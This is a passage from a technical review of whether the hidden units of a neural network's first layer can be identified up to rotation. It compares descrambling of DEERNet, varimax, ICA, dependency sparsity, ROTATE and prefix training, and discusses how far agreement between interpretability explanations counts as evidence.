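The band of frequencies up to ten cycles consists of the constant wave and ten pairs of sines and cosines. The closed form for P shows that it holds the 21 input patterns with the largest variance in the hidden layer. If the variances are all different, every exact solution has the same share outside the band, because shifting a wave's phase does not change its frequency. The differences between the four solutions therefore reflect how fully each run minimised the score. Gradient descent can easily stop too early here because patterns that hardly vary in the data have almost no effect on the score, though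 they count fully towards the norm of the weights.

The eigensolver's figure shows that W1 is within about 1% of a matrix of rank 21, which the singular values of the raw matrix would also show. But a random matrix of rank 21 would have a perfect cutoff after descrambling, so the band is not evidence that the layer filters its input.

Low rank also explains how such different rotations can give such similar weights. W1 uses only about 21 hidden directions, and how P rotates the others has almost no effect on P W1.

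For the second layer, Sule and colleagues took the principal directions of the preactivations and, like Amey and colleagues, found curves that resembled orthogonal polynomials. The table of inner products between these curves and the first 20 Chebyshev polynomials was roughly banded, so each curve was mostly a combination of a few polynomials of neighbouring degree. The two methods were likely to agree because neither rotates the output side of this layer.

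### The same layer with different data

The same researchers also descrambled DEERNet's first layer using noise instead of its recordings. The band still appeared in the Fourier picture, but the notch at zero frequency disappeared.

If the notch is a gap at hidden frequency zero, using white noise as the input was bound to remove it. For white inputs, the descrambled weights are T S V^T, with the strengths in decreasing order. The strongest pattern is therefore at hidden frequency zero, so no network can have a gap there. With real recordings, the order depends on variance, so a pattern that the layer amplifies only weakly can take the lowest hidden frequency if it varies a lot in the data. The slow background in a DEER signal might be such a pattern.

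If the notch is instead a gap at input frequency zero, rotating the hidden layer cannot remove it completely, because rotation does not change how strongly the layer responds to a constant input.

### A test against the physics

Sule and colleagues asked whether the notch came from W1 or was an artefact of the matrix D or the training data. If DEERNet were a linear network, the right singular vectors of W1 should resemble the left singular vectors of K. K is the matrix form of the DEER integral and can be computed from the physics alone. They weighted both sets of vectors by their singular values and applied a two-dimensional Fourier transform. Both transforms contained cubic streaks, and the one from W1 looked like a noisier version of the one from K.

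This is better evidence than the descrambled picture, because the right singular vectors do not depend on D or on a rotation of the hidden layer. But it does not rule out the influence of the training data, which contain the same physical patterns. The comparison was also visual, with no measure of similarity.

The match tests the cubic relationship more directly than the notch filter, which Sule and colleagues take it to support, because K describes the ideal signal without the background that a notch would remove. They also suggest that the first layer acts as a pseudo-inverse of K. The pseudo-inverse and the transpose K^T have the same input patterns and differ only in their strengths, so similar patterns aren't evidence for one over the other. If K amplifies a pattern by s, then K^T also amplifies its counterpart by s, while the pseudo-inverse amplifies it by 1/s. Because both pictures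 weight the patterns by strength, a close match would, if anything, favour K^T.

### Why changing the score is not enough

No score that depends only on P W1, or on the rotated preactivations P W1 x, can distinguish W1 from R W1, for the same reason that smoothness cannot.

A procedure with such a score returns the true W1 only if the true W1 happens to have the best score. How likely that is depends on what the score measures.

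### Varimax

Statisticians have the same problem in factor analysis, which explains many measured variables, such as answers to a questionnaire, in terms of a few hidden ones. The data determine the matrix of weights connecting the hidden variables to the measured ones only up to a rotation or a more general mixing. Varimax (1958) chooses a rotation that makes this matrix nearly sparse, so that each hidden variable affects only some of the measured ones.

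Applied to a first layer, varimax would maximise the sum over the rows of

(1/d) Σ_j b_ij⁴ - ((1/d) Σ_j b_ij²)²

where b_ij are the entries of P W1 and d is the number of inputs. This is the variance of the squared weights in each row. It is high if a row has a few large weights and the rest are close to zero.

In the two-neuron network, the squared weights in each row are 0.36 and 0.64, and the varimax score is 0.04. Rotating W1 into the identity matrix raises the score to its maximum of 0.5. Because the true rows are not sparse, varimax returns the input axes instead.

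#### A bias that more data cannot remove

Varimax can also fail when the true matrix is sparse. Consider a layer with five inputs and

W1 = [1, 1, 0, 0, 1; 0, 0, 1, 1, 0.5]

Each neuron has two inputs of its own, and they share the fifth. The varimax score is 0.450. Turning the hidden layer by 4.5 degrees raises it to 0.460 and gives

P W1 = [1.00, 1.00, 0.08, 0.08, 1.04; -0.08, -0.08, 1.00, 1.00, 0.42]

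All four zeros have disappeared, even though varimax started with the exact weights.

*Beyond Vintage Rotation* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem arises whenever the score is differentiable in every entry and its slope is zero where that entry is zero. Most classical scores meet this condition because they are smooth and ignore signs. A small rotation by θ turns a zero weight into one proportional to θ, which changes the score only in proportion to θ². Changes in the larger weights can affect the score in proportion to θ, so unless these effects cancel, a small rotation away from the sparse matrix improves the score.

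The resulting error depends only on the true matrix, so collecting more data does not reduce it. In simulations with a true row of (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), varimax estimates were fairly accurate but clearly off-centre. Under some assumptions about the matrix, the error vanishes as the number of measured variables grows, but Cui and colleagues note that it can still exceed the sampling error.

Their alternative, Folomin, uses a score that has a sharp kink at zero and is flat for large weights. Moving a weight away from zero therefore worsens the score immediately, while small changes to large weights don't affect it. They prove that a sufficiently sparse true matrix is then a strict local optimum, though the search still has to start close enough to find it.

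An input is private if it has a nonzero weight to only one neuron. A weight matrix is "sufficiently sparse" if its nonzero weights are not too small and every neuron has more private inputs than there are inputs in any group that connects to several neurons in nearly the same proportions. The five-input layer meets this condition because each neuron has two private inputs and only one input is shared. Under this condition, the sparse matrix is unique up to the order and scale of its rows, even among all invertible mixtures of those rows.

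Cui and colleagues study statistical models with hidden variables, not neural networks. Training rarely makes weights in a fully connected first layer exactly zero. There is usually no reason to expect such a layer to have private inputs, and the two-neuron network has none.

### Independence and kurtosis

Varimax becomes a form of ICA if the signals are white and the varimax formula averages over examples instead of inputs. Every rotated signal then has a mean square of one, so the second term of the formula is constant and only the average fourth power varies. Maximising it is the same as maximising kurtosis, which is one way to do ICA. This form of ICA favours hidden signals that are extreme on few examples, whereas varimax on weights favours hidden units that depend on few inputs.

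ICA has a unique answer, up to order and scale, if the signals are mixtures of independent sources and at most one source is Gaussian. When applied to preactivations, it describes the sources in the data rather than W1, but when applied to activations it can identify the neurons if their activations are independent.

#### Language-model activations

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to language models. At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) by a long vector of activations, called the residual stream. Liu and Han whitened a million of these vectors per layer and searched for the rotation that made the coordinates least Gaussian.

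Standard ICA converged on only two of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Scaling every activation vector to length one beforehand raised this to eight, and counting a layer as converged once about 95% of its components had settled raised it to ten. So even when ICA's answer is unique in theory, a few directions may keep changing in practice.

They then compared the ICA components with the directions found by sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few active directions out of many thousands. For each ICA component, they found the closest autoencoder direction in the same layer, measured by the absolute cosine of the angle between the two. The table gives the lowest, median and highest of these cosines among the components they had sampled for inspection.

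| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The best match is likely to be above zero even by chance, because the autoencoders have so many directions. In GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, the closest of 30,000 random directions would have an absolute cosine of about 0.15. The median match is far better than that, but the lowest is no better than chance. In the three lowest matches, the autoencoder direction was also inactive on the text that most strongly activated the ICA component. In the other six, it was active.

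Liu and Han conclude that ICA and sparse autoencoders find related but different structure. The results must differ somewhat, because ICA returns at most as many components as there are dimensions, while a sparse autoencoder can have many times more. Both methods are used here to find directions in activations, mostly in later layers, rather than to identify first-layer weights.

### Dependency sparsity

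ICA cannot find a rotation when the signals are isotropic Gaussian, and some training methods deliberately produce such signals. LeJEPA, for example, trains an encoder to give similar representations to related observations, such as consecutive video frames, while keeping the representations Gaussian. Suppose the observations x come from independent Gaussian variables z, such as the positions of objects. Under certain assumptions about how z changes over time, the best encoder returns Q z, where Q is an unknown rotation.

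Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, find Q by looking at the set of observed quantities that each hidden variable affects, which they call its footprint. If one variable affects pixels 1 and 2, and another affects pixels 2 and 3, there are four dependencies in total. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees produces two new variables that each affect all three pixels, which makes six. In general, mixing two variables with footprints A and B gives both new variables the union of A and B as their footprint, so the total number of dependencies rises unless A and B are the same.

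Their theorem has two main conditions:

- No two hidden variables have the same footprint, though one footprint may contain another.
- For each observed quantity, no fixed weighted sum of its derivatives with respect to the variables that affect it is zero everywhere, unless all the coefficients are zero.

Every rotation that minimises the number of dependencies then recovers the individual variables, up to order and sign. The second condition prevents a rotation from artificially lowering the count by cancelling a dependency.

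In practice, Zheng and colleagues estimate the derivatives by local regressions and minimise the sum of their absolute values. This is easier than minimising the number of nonzero derivatives, but can in principle favour a different rotation. They measure success as the average correlation between each true variable and its matching estimate. On two sets of simulated images, each with eight hidden variables, the rotation raised this average from 0.625 to 0.958 and from 0.591 to 0.961, without changing the total information about the variables.

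PCA, varimax and FastICA left the variables nearly as mixed as with no rotation. This agrees with the theory, since these methods use only the distribution of the representation, which is Gaussian here. The result is not a general ranking of the methods, because ICA could have used the non-Gaussian structure of the hidden variables if they had had any.

#### Why this does not transfer directly to W1

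The theorem is about the variables that generate the data, not about neurons. The simplest way to apply the idea to a first layer would be to choose the P that gives P W1 the fewest nonzero entries. But preactivations are linear functions of the input, so their derivatives are constant and the second condition generally fails. In the two-neuron network, W1 has four nonzero entries and the identity matrix has two, so this count would select the input axes, as varimax does. When Zheng and colleagues made all their observations linear in the hidden variables, their method also returned a mixed rotation. Making about a tenth of each observation nonlinear was enough to raise the average correlation to 0.9.

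Counting the outputs that depend on each hidden neuron would use the nonlinearity, but it works only if different neurons affect different outputs. In most networks, each hidden neuron connects to every output. The two-neuron network has only one output, and both neurons affect it. Gradient jumps and Hessians can still identify such neurons because they measure how the derivatives change between inputs, as well as which ones are nonzero.

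### Splitting one neuron's weights

All the rotations described so far mix hidden units. ROTATE, a method for language models, instead starts from one known neuron and rotates its weight vector within the space of its inputs. It can therefore take the rows of the stored weights as the neurons.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, use the model's output matrix U, which converts any vector in the residual stream into one score per vocabulary token. They rotate a neuron's weight vector w to find a vector v whose token scores have high kurtosis, meaning that a few tokens have extreme scores and most have scores near the average. A penalty keeps v close to w. They call v a vocabulary channel. They then mask the tokens that contributed most and repeat the search, up to 50 times per neuron.

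ROTATE uses a reflection as the rotation. A reflection can turn w into any other vector of the same length, and length does not affect kurtosis. ROTATE therefore effectively searches over all directions, and only the penalty ties the result to the neuron.

#### Is the result stable?

Avrahamy and colleagues ran the method with four random seeds on 50 neurons from layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it. Matched channels from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.9. Their sets of top tokens had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.8 (the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both sets). The order of the channels sometimes differed between runs.

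This stability depends on the masking. Without it, 20 separate runs on the same neuron mostly found a single direction, and their channels together accounted for only 19% of the length of w, compared with 78% with masking. The kurtosis score therefore strongly favors one direction for each neuron, and the later channels depend on the masking rule as well as the score.

All the runs for a neuron used the same w and the same U, so their agreement shows that the search is repeatable but not that the neuron uses the channels. The top tokens of a channel had a median rank of 122,302 in the neuron's list of 256,000 token scores. Avrahamy and colleagues take this to mean that channels reveal tokens that the raw weights hide, but tokens unrelated to the neuron would have roughly the same median rank, which gives some reason for caution.

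Tests of behaviour provide better evidence. A language model described each channel and wrote sentences to match the description. For 46% to 47% of the channels in Gemma's layers 4 and 18, these sentences activated the neuron significantly more than neutral ones did, compared with 17% to 24% for a random baseline. FastICA reached 25%, even though it also maximises kurtosis. But it was applied to different data, the embeddings of the tokens most and least similar to w, so the algorithm is not the only difference between the methods.

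ROTATE needs a fixed matrix that connects the weight vector to labelled tokens, so it does not apply directly to a network like DEERNet. Avrahamy and colleagues tested it on neurons inside language models, not on first-layer weights.

### Choosing the rotation during training

Training can also align the hidden units with a chosen set of directions. Bao and colleagues did this for linear autoencoders by giving each hidden unit a different penalty. Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er (*Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning*, 2026) instead train the first unit to do the task alone, the first two to do it together, and so on up to the full layer.

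In a linear autoencoder, the best reconstruction from the first m units is the projection onto the top m principal directions. Subtracting the best reconstruction from the first m - 1 units leaves the component along the mth direction, so unit m must contribute that component. If the data's variances along the principal directions all differ, the rows of W1 are therefore the principal directions, in order. Talukder and colleagues require the decoder's columns to be perpendicular unit vectors, which leaves only the signs undetermined.

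Rotating the first two units by an angle θ raises the loss for the first unit by (σ_1² - σ_2²) sin²θ, where σ_1² and σ_2² are the variances along the first two principal directions. The slope is shallow when the two variances are close together, as it was for Bao and colleagues' penalties. In experiments on synthetic data and images of clothing, most units matched the principal directions nearly perfectly, but the match was slightly worse for the later units, whose variances were small and close together. Training only on the first 2 units, the first 4, the first 8 and so on still allows rotations within each block.

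The preferred directions depend on the task. If the goal is to separate classes instead of reconstructing the input, the best directions are those with the most variation between classes relative to the variation within each class. Talukder and colleagues recovered these directions almost perfectly on synthetic data but not on the clothing images. They attribute the weaker result to difficulties in training.

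Unlike descrambling, this method changes the network, so the rows of W1 are the weights of its neurons. But it cannot show how a network trained in the usual way arranges its hidden units.

### The procedures side by side

The table lists what each procedure needs and what it can recover. "Neurons" means the rows of W1 in an ordinary relu or tanh network, up to order and sign or scale.

| Procedure | Works from | What it looks for | What stays undetermined | Can it recover the neurons? |
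|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD of W1 | First-layer weights | Perpendicular input patterns, by strength | Signs, and mixing of equally strong patterns | No, unless the rows are perpendicular and differ in length |
| Smoothness descrambling | First-layer weights and preactivations | Smooth hidden signals | Phases, and mixing of patterns with equal variance | Only if the true order and weights happen to give the smoothest signals |
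| Varimax | Any weight matrix | Rows with a few large weights | Order and signs | Only if W1 is nearly sparse, and often with a bias |
| Folomin | Estimated weights of a statistical model | Many weights at zero | Order and signs | Yes, if each neuron has enough private inputs and the search starts nearby |
| ICA on preactivations | Mixed preactivations | Independent signals | Order and scale | Only if W1 separates the data into its sources |
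| ICA on activations | Mixed activations and the inputs | Independent signals | Order and scale | Yes, if the activations are independent |
| ICA Lens | Language-model activations | Non-Gaussian directions | Order and signs, and components that do not settle | Not its aim |
| DSReg | A learned representation and the observations | Few dependencies | Order and signs | Not its aim, as it recovers variables that generate the data |
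| ROTATE | One neuron's weights and the output matrix U | Extreme scores for a few tokens | The order of the channels, and some variation between runs | No, it splits neurons that are already known |
| Full-prefix training | The training process | Good results from the first m units, for every m | Signs, in the linear case | It sets the neurons' directions instead of recovering them |
| Gradient jumps and Hessians | Outputs or gradients at chosen inputs | Changes in the derivatives caused by single neurons | Order, and sign or scale | Yes, under conditions on the rows and the activation function |

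## What agreement and disagreement between explanations show

For the two-neuron network, varimax, the diagonal-sum score, a count of nonzero weights, and ICA on preactivations from inputs of +1 and -1 all return the input axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Neither axis is a neuron's weight row. The procedures agree because each gives the same result for every rotated version R W1, and one of those versions is the identity matrix, which happens to be the best version by all four criteria.

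Agreement between explanations supports a claim only if they would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. For descrambled weights, that depends on what the explanations have in common.

### Four kinds of agreement

The table lists the common causes that could produce each kind of agreement, and a control that would help to tell them apart.

| Agreement between | Possible shared cause | Control |
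|---|---|---|
| Solvers of one objective | Algebra, if the objective has essentially one answer | Run the same solvers on random weights |
| Different objectives | The criteria, if they favour similar matrices or depend only on W1^T W1 and the data | Multiply W1 by a random rotation and repeat |
| Different datasets | The criterion, or properties that the datasets share | Replace the inputs with white noise |
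| Independently trained networks | The training data or the criterion | Descramble untrained networks with the same data |

Sule and colleagues' four solutions for DEERNet's first layer gave nearly the same descrambled weights, so they belong in the first row. Random weights should produce the same agreement, because their theorem for white inputs holds whether or not the network has been trained. It requires only distinct singular values and at least as many inputs as hidden units.

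Disagreement between objectives can be equally uninformative. For the layer [2, 0; 0, 1], maximizing the diagonal sum leaves the weights unchanged, while maximizing smoothness gives [1.41, -0.71; 1.41, 0.71]. These matrices look different, but both have the Gram matrix [4, 0; 0, 1], so they describe the same preactivations in different coordinates. If their Gram matrices differed, at least one of them would not be a rotation of the layer.

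Agreement between datasets is stronger evidence about W1 when the datasets have little in common. Two collections of DEER recordings would both contain smooth oscillations, so they could produce similar pictures for that reason alone. Sule and colleagues ran the white-noise control on DEERNet's first layer. This control removes the influence of the recordings but not of the smoothness score.

The 100 DEERNet networks shared both their kind of training data and the smoothness score, so either could have produced their agreement.

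### What random weights would show

Descrambling an untrained network with real recordings would separate the effects of training from those of the data and the score. It is unclear whether anyone has run this control on a first layer, but we can estimate the result. Suppose the entries of W1 are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1/m, and a few perpendicular directions e_1, e_2, ... carry most of the variance in the data, with each carrying a clearly different amount.

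1. A large random matrix roughly preserves the lengths of a few fixed vectors and the angles between them. The vectors W1 e_i are therefore nearly perpendicular, with lengths near one, so they are close to the principal directions u_i of the preactivations.
2. Descrambling shows the input patterns q_i = W1^T u_i, which are close to W1^T W1 e_i.
3. This is e_i plus a random error of length about √(d/m), where d is the number of inputs.

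With 256 inputs and 256 hidden units, the error vector is about as long as e_i, so each leading pattern has a cosine of about 0.71 with a principal direction of the data. The matching patterns of two separate untrained networks have a cosine of about 0.5 with each other, compared with about 0.06 for unrelated random vectors.

An untrained layer would probably also show interlocking waves, though noisier ones, and the pictures from many untrained networks would even agree with one another. Attributing a feature of DEERNet's picture to training therefore requires showing that it is absent or much weaker in untrained networks. The cubic curve is the most important feature to check, because the recordings already contain frequencies that depend on the cube of the distance.

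### Weight covariances that recur between networks

The best evidence on what separately trained networks share comes from image classifiers, mostly from layers after the first. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, propose that each neuron's weight row is like a random draw from a probability distribution, and that this distribution is the same in every training run. Two runs then have different neurons, but for any inputs x and x' the average

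(1/m) Σ φ(w_i · x) φ(w_i · x')

over the m neurons approaches the same value in both runs as m grows. Apart from scale, this is the inner product of the two activation vectors. If all such inner products match, the two networks' activations differ only by a rotation, by the same argument that showed this for matrices with equal Gram matrices.

The next layer's weights act on these rotated activations, so the distribution of those weights must rotate too. Guth and colleagues call this the rainbow model. Its rotations relate one network to another, and they do not imply that the hidden layer of a single ReLU network can be rotated without changing the network's function.

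The covariance of the weight rows is the quantity that should recur. Guth and colleagues estimate it as W^T W / m, the layer's Gram matrix divided by the number of neurons. For layers after the first, they must rotate the input activations of different networks into a common frame before comparing covariances.

They tested this on scattering networks, which are classifiers that keep their spatial filters fixed and learn only how to combine channels. In the second layer of networks trained on small colour photographs, the leading eigenvectors of the covariance recurred from run to run, while the remaining eigenvalues looked like those of random starting weights. About 30 of the 128 dimensions were enough to preserve classification accuracy. As the networks widened, their covariances approached those of a very wide reference network. The first layer converged differently because its number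 of inputs does not grow with the width.

#### Are individual neurons interchangeable?

In one deeper scattering network, Guth and colleagues replaced the trained weights with new Gaussian draws that had the estimated covariances. The new networks were about as accurate as the trained ones when they were wide enough. In a network like this, a detailed account of one neuron largely describes a random draw, and a different draw would have worked about as well.

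The Gaussian approximation gets worse for narrow networks and harder tasks. In the two-neuron network, for example, replacing the rows with (1, 0) and (0, 1) leaves the covariance unchanged but raises the output at x = (1, 0) from 0.6 to 1. With only two neurons, there is no averaging over many draws, so the output still depends on the particular rows.

#### How much comes from the data

Guth and colleagues also compared the weights' leading directions with the principal directions of the layer's input activations, which they could compute without class labels for that layer. The principal directions captured the learned weights almost as well as the weights' own eigenvectors, especially in early layers. Much of the agreement between networks can therefore come from the data.

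The task alone does not require such agreement. In the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, for example, many different hidden representations produce the same outputs. The recurring covariances are therefore evidence about training as well as data, but not evidence that separate training runs produce the same neurons.

### The random-label comparison

In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) trained some networks on images with random class labels, as a control to separate the effect of the images from that of the labels. A network can memorise random labels, but they contain no information about what the images show.

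They first examined the spatial filters of a convolutional network with eight convolutional layers. For each layer, they averaged the covariance of the filter weights over all pairs of channels and computed its eigenvectors. From the second layer onwards, the eigenvectors had much the same patterns for filters of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 pixels and for three image collections, but the first layer had different patterns.

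The common patterns reappeared, slightly distorted, in a network trained on random labels, even though that network also trained for twice as long, at a higher learning rate and without two standard training aids. The patterns are therefore weak evidence about how a network recognises objects. They may be similar partly for an algebraic reason. If the covariance between two filter positions depends mainly on the distance between them, the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are close to waves, whatever the network has learned.

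To study the weights between channels, Guth and Ménard froze the spatial filters and trained only the channel weights. They scored similarity on a scale where 0 is the value after a random rotation of one covariance, and 1 is the highest value to expect given the limited number of neurons. The results depended on the labels:

- Networks trained on real labels from different random starts had very similar leading eigenvectors.
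- Networks trained on different image collections also shared many of them, but less so in deeper layers.
- Networks trained on two different sets of random labels were similar to each other up to about the fifth layer.
- A network trained on real labels and one trained on random labels had a similarity of only about 0.2.

If the images alone had determined the channel weights, the last comparison should also have given a high score. The agreement between networks trained on real labels therefore depends on the task as well as the images. However, the random-label networks in this experiment trained four times as long, so labels were not the only difference.

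#### What carries over to the first layer

First layers can be compared across networks without fitting a rotation. As Guth and Ménard point out, every network receives the same pixels in the same order, so the eigenvectors of W1^T W1 are already in a common frame. These eigenvectors are the columns of V in the SVD, so V can be compared directly. The same comparison would work for the 100 DEERNet networks, and it would remove the smoothness score as a possible cause of their agreement.

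Such a comparison still has to allow for random starting weights. If the entries of an m × d weight matrix are independent with variance one, the eigenvalues of W1^T W1 / m spread out to about

(1 + √(d/m))²

although the true covariance treats all directions alike. For a square matrix this limit is 4, so an untrained layer can seem to prefer some input directions strongly. Guth and Ménard keep only the eigenvalues above the limit and shrink them to correct for the same sampling noise.

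### Rotations between language models

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested whether features learned from one language model work in another, using nine separately trained versions of Pythia-70m, a small public model. McCann studied the residual stream, to which every layer of a transformer adds its output, rather than a first layer.

McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one model's activations and applied it to the other models' activations. Without any adjustment, explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean, was negative in most layers. McCann then used a batch of text to find the rotation that brought each pair of models' activations closest together. After this rotation, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

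High reconstruction scores are weaker evidence of shared features than they seem. Using a much smaller transformer trained to track brackets, McCann also gave the autoencoder Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The explained variance was 0.94 to 0.98 for the noise and 0.976 to 0.990 for another network's rotated activations. Matching the covariance is therefore almost enough for a high score, whether or not the features match.

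Comparing the activity of individual features is a stricter test. Across the layers of Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activity in two models was between 0.01 and 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. This is clear evidence that the models share structure, but their features are still far from matching completely.

#### A suspicious match between autoencoders

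Before any rotation, the output directions of autoencoders trained on different Pythia models had average best-match cosines of 0.91 to 0.93. McCann concludes that output directions can agree even when an autoencoder trained on one model fails on the other.

But if a random rotation separates the models' coordinates, their features should not line up until that rotation is undone. The best match among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.16. The autoencoders may have started training from the same random weights and changed little, which would explain a closer match. Training them again from different random weights would test this.

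#### Is the rotation random?

McCann also argues that the rotation between two models looks like a uniformly random one. Its average distance from the identity is 31.99, and the prediction for a random rotation in 512 dimensions is 32.00. However,

‖R - I‖² = 2d - 2 tr(R)

so the distance depends only on the sum of R's diagonal entries. A simple reordering that leaves no unit in its original place has a diagonal sum of zero and a distance of exactly 32. A better test is to look for the reordering closest to R. The best one reduced the distance only to 29.6, which is about what a random rotation would give. Reordering therefore does not explain the difference between the models.

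Such rotations are plausible in a residual stream, because no nonlinear function acts on its entries separately. In McCann's small transformer, rotating the residual stream is an exact symmetry once the neighbouring weights absorb the scale factors of a normalisation step. The hidden layer of a relu network lacks this symmetry, so the result does not imply that first-layer neurons are equally arbitrary.

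Even in the small transformer, similar activations did not mean similar weights. After the best alignment McCann found, the mean squared difference between matching weights was at least 0.26 in one or more weight matrices of every pair, far above the preset threshold of 0.001. Steering vectors, directions that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, did not transfer properly between the Pythia models, but McCann tested them only without the rotation.

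### How many explanations fit one network?

Even within a single network, several explanations may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways:

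- They listed the parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, called circuits. For each circuit, they looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates consistently.
- They wrote down formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that play the roles of the formula's intermediate values. To check a match, they replaced a group's activations with those from another input and compared the output with the formula's after the same replacement.

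The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 interpretations in total. The second search tested only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

Some of this variety comes from turning continuous activations into zeros and ones. In another XOR network, a neuron that receives the values A and B from two other neurons counts as "A or B" or as "A and not B", depending on which of its activations map to 1. But the searches also found different circuits and different formulas, which cannot all describe the same mechanism.

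As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, but did not generally make the explanation unique.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Combining any one of these with all the earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least 3,209.

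If a unique explanation is not necessary, they suggest judging explanations by how useful they are for prediction and control. If it is necessary, they recommend stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

#### A stricter standard of faithfulness

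In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that each model has a unique ideal explanation, contained in its own computations. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the model's activations at every layer, so producing the same outputs is not enough.

For a first layer, this standard gives one answer only after someone has decided what counts as a match. If the explanation must give each neuron's activation, W1 passes and a rotated version generally fails. If any reversible translation of the activations is acceptable, every P W1 passes as a description of the preactivations, because P^-1 recovers the originals. In a ReLU network, the nonlinearity is a reason to choose the neurons as the coordinates to match, but a linear network gives no such reason.

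### The dispute over rotated descriptions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that a change to a hidden direction can control a network's output in a misleading way. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) discusses an example from the 2023 paper, a linear network with one input x. Its three hidden neurons take the values (x, 0, x), and its output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is x. Only the third neuron passes on the input, because the first varies with x but has an output weight of zero, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

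The disputed intervention replaces the component of the hidden vector along (1, 1, 0) with its value for another input, x'. This adds (x' - x)/2 to both of the first two neurons. The second neuron's output weight is 2, so the output changes from x to x'. The intervention controls the output perfectly, but through a neuron that is inactive whenever the network runs normally, which Makelov and colleagues call an illusion.

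Wu and colleagues reject the label. If we rotate the first two hidden units by 45 degrees, the three contributions to the output become

x - x + x

and either the first or the third can serve as the place where the network represents its input. Wu and colleagues accept both descriptions, because linear algebra has no preferred basis and the relevant interventions on either one change the output as predicted. They add that complex models are likely to have several fully correct descriptions.

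Wu and colleagues also object that the test for an illusion can reject the third neuron itself. For x = 1 and x' = 5, replacing the third neuron's value gives an output of 5. When they keep only the part of this neuron's direction that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output is 1.8. This objection depends on how that part is scaled. If we rescale it to length one, the output is 5 for both the third neuron and the disputed direction, so the test rejects neither.

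Part of the dispute is about evidence from real language models. For one task, Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that many directions could pass such a test and that a fitted direction should also work on new examples. The same applies to any rotation chosen to fit activations.

The two sides partly want different things from an explanation. Someone who wants to know which neurons carry information in normal operation has good reason to exclude the second neuron, but either basis can be used to predict the effects of certain interventions.

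### Which claims about a first layer survive rotation

Two rotated versions of W1 conflict only if someone makes claims that depend on the rotation. The table compares four claims about a first layer.

| Claim | Still true after rotating the hidden units? | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The layer ignores input direction v | Yes, and after any invertible mixing | Add v to an input and check that the preactivations stay the same |
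| The layer amplifies v by a factor s | Yes | Compare the lengths of W1 v and v |
| Input pattern q has hidden frequency k | Not in general | Repeat with another score or dataset |
| Neuron i has weights w | Not in general | Look for the jump in the gradient where w · x = 0 |

In the two-neuron network, a reader who confuses the first kind of claim with the last can get both prediction and control wrong. Suppose someone rotates the network's first layer into the identity matrix and treats the new rows as neurons with output weights -0.2 and 1.4. On this account, removing the first hidden coordinate at x = (1, 0) should raise the output from -0.2 to 0. In the real network, removing that coordinate from the preactivations lowers the output from 0.6 to 0.

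The identity matrix is still a correct description of the preactivations. The first coordinate in this description is x_1, and removing it has the same effect as setting x_1 to zero in the input. The error comes from assuming that relu acts on the new coordinates.

Wu and colleagues' acceptance of several bases applies only partly to first layers. Rotated units can replace the neurons of a linear network, but in a relu network they can only describe the preactivations.

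The counts of Méloux and colleagues also have limited implications for rotated hidden layers. The explanations they count involve different circuits and logic gates, whereas a reader who knows P can convert W1 into P W1 and back. A first layer can have infinitely many such descriptions that all agree on which input patterns it amplifies.

The readings of DEERNet's first layer divide in the same way. If the layer is a low-pass filter on the input, adding a fast oscillation to a recording will hardly change the preactivations. The cube-root conversion is a claim about hidden frequencies, which another score could change without changing the network or any of its outputs.
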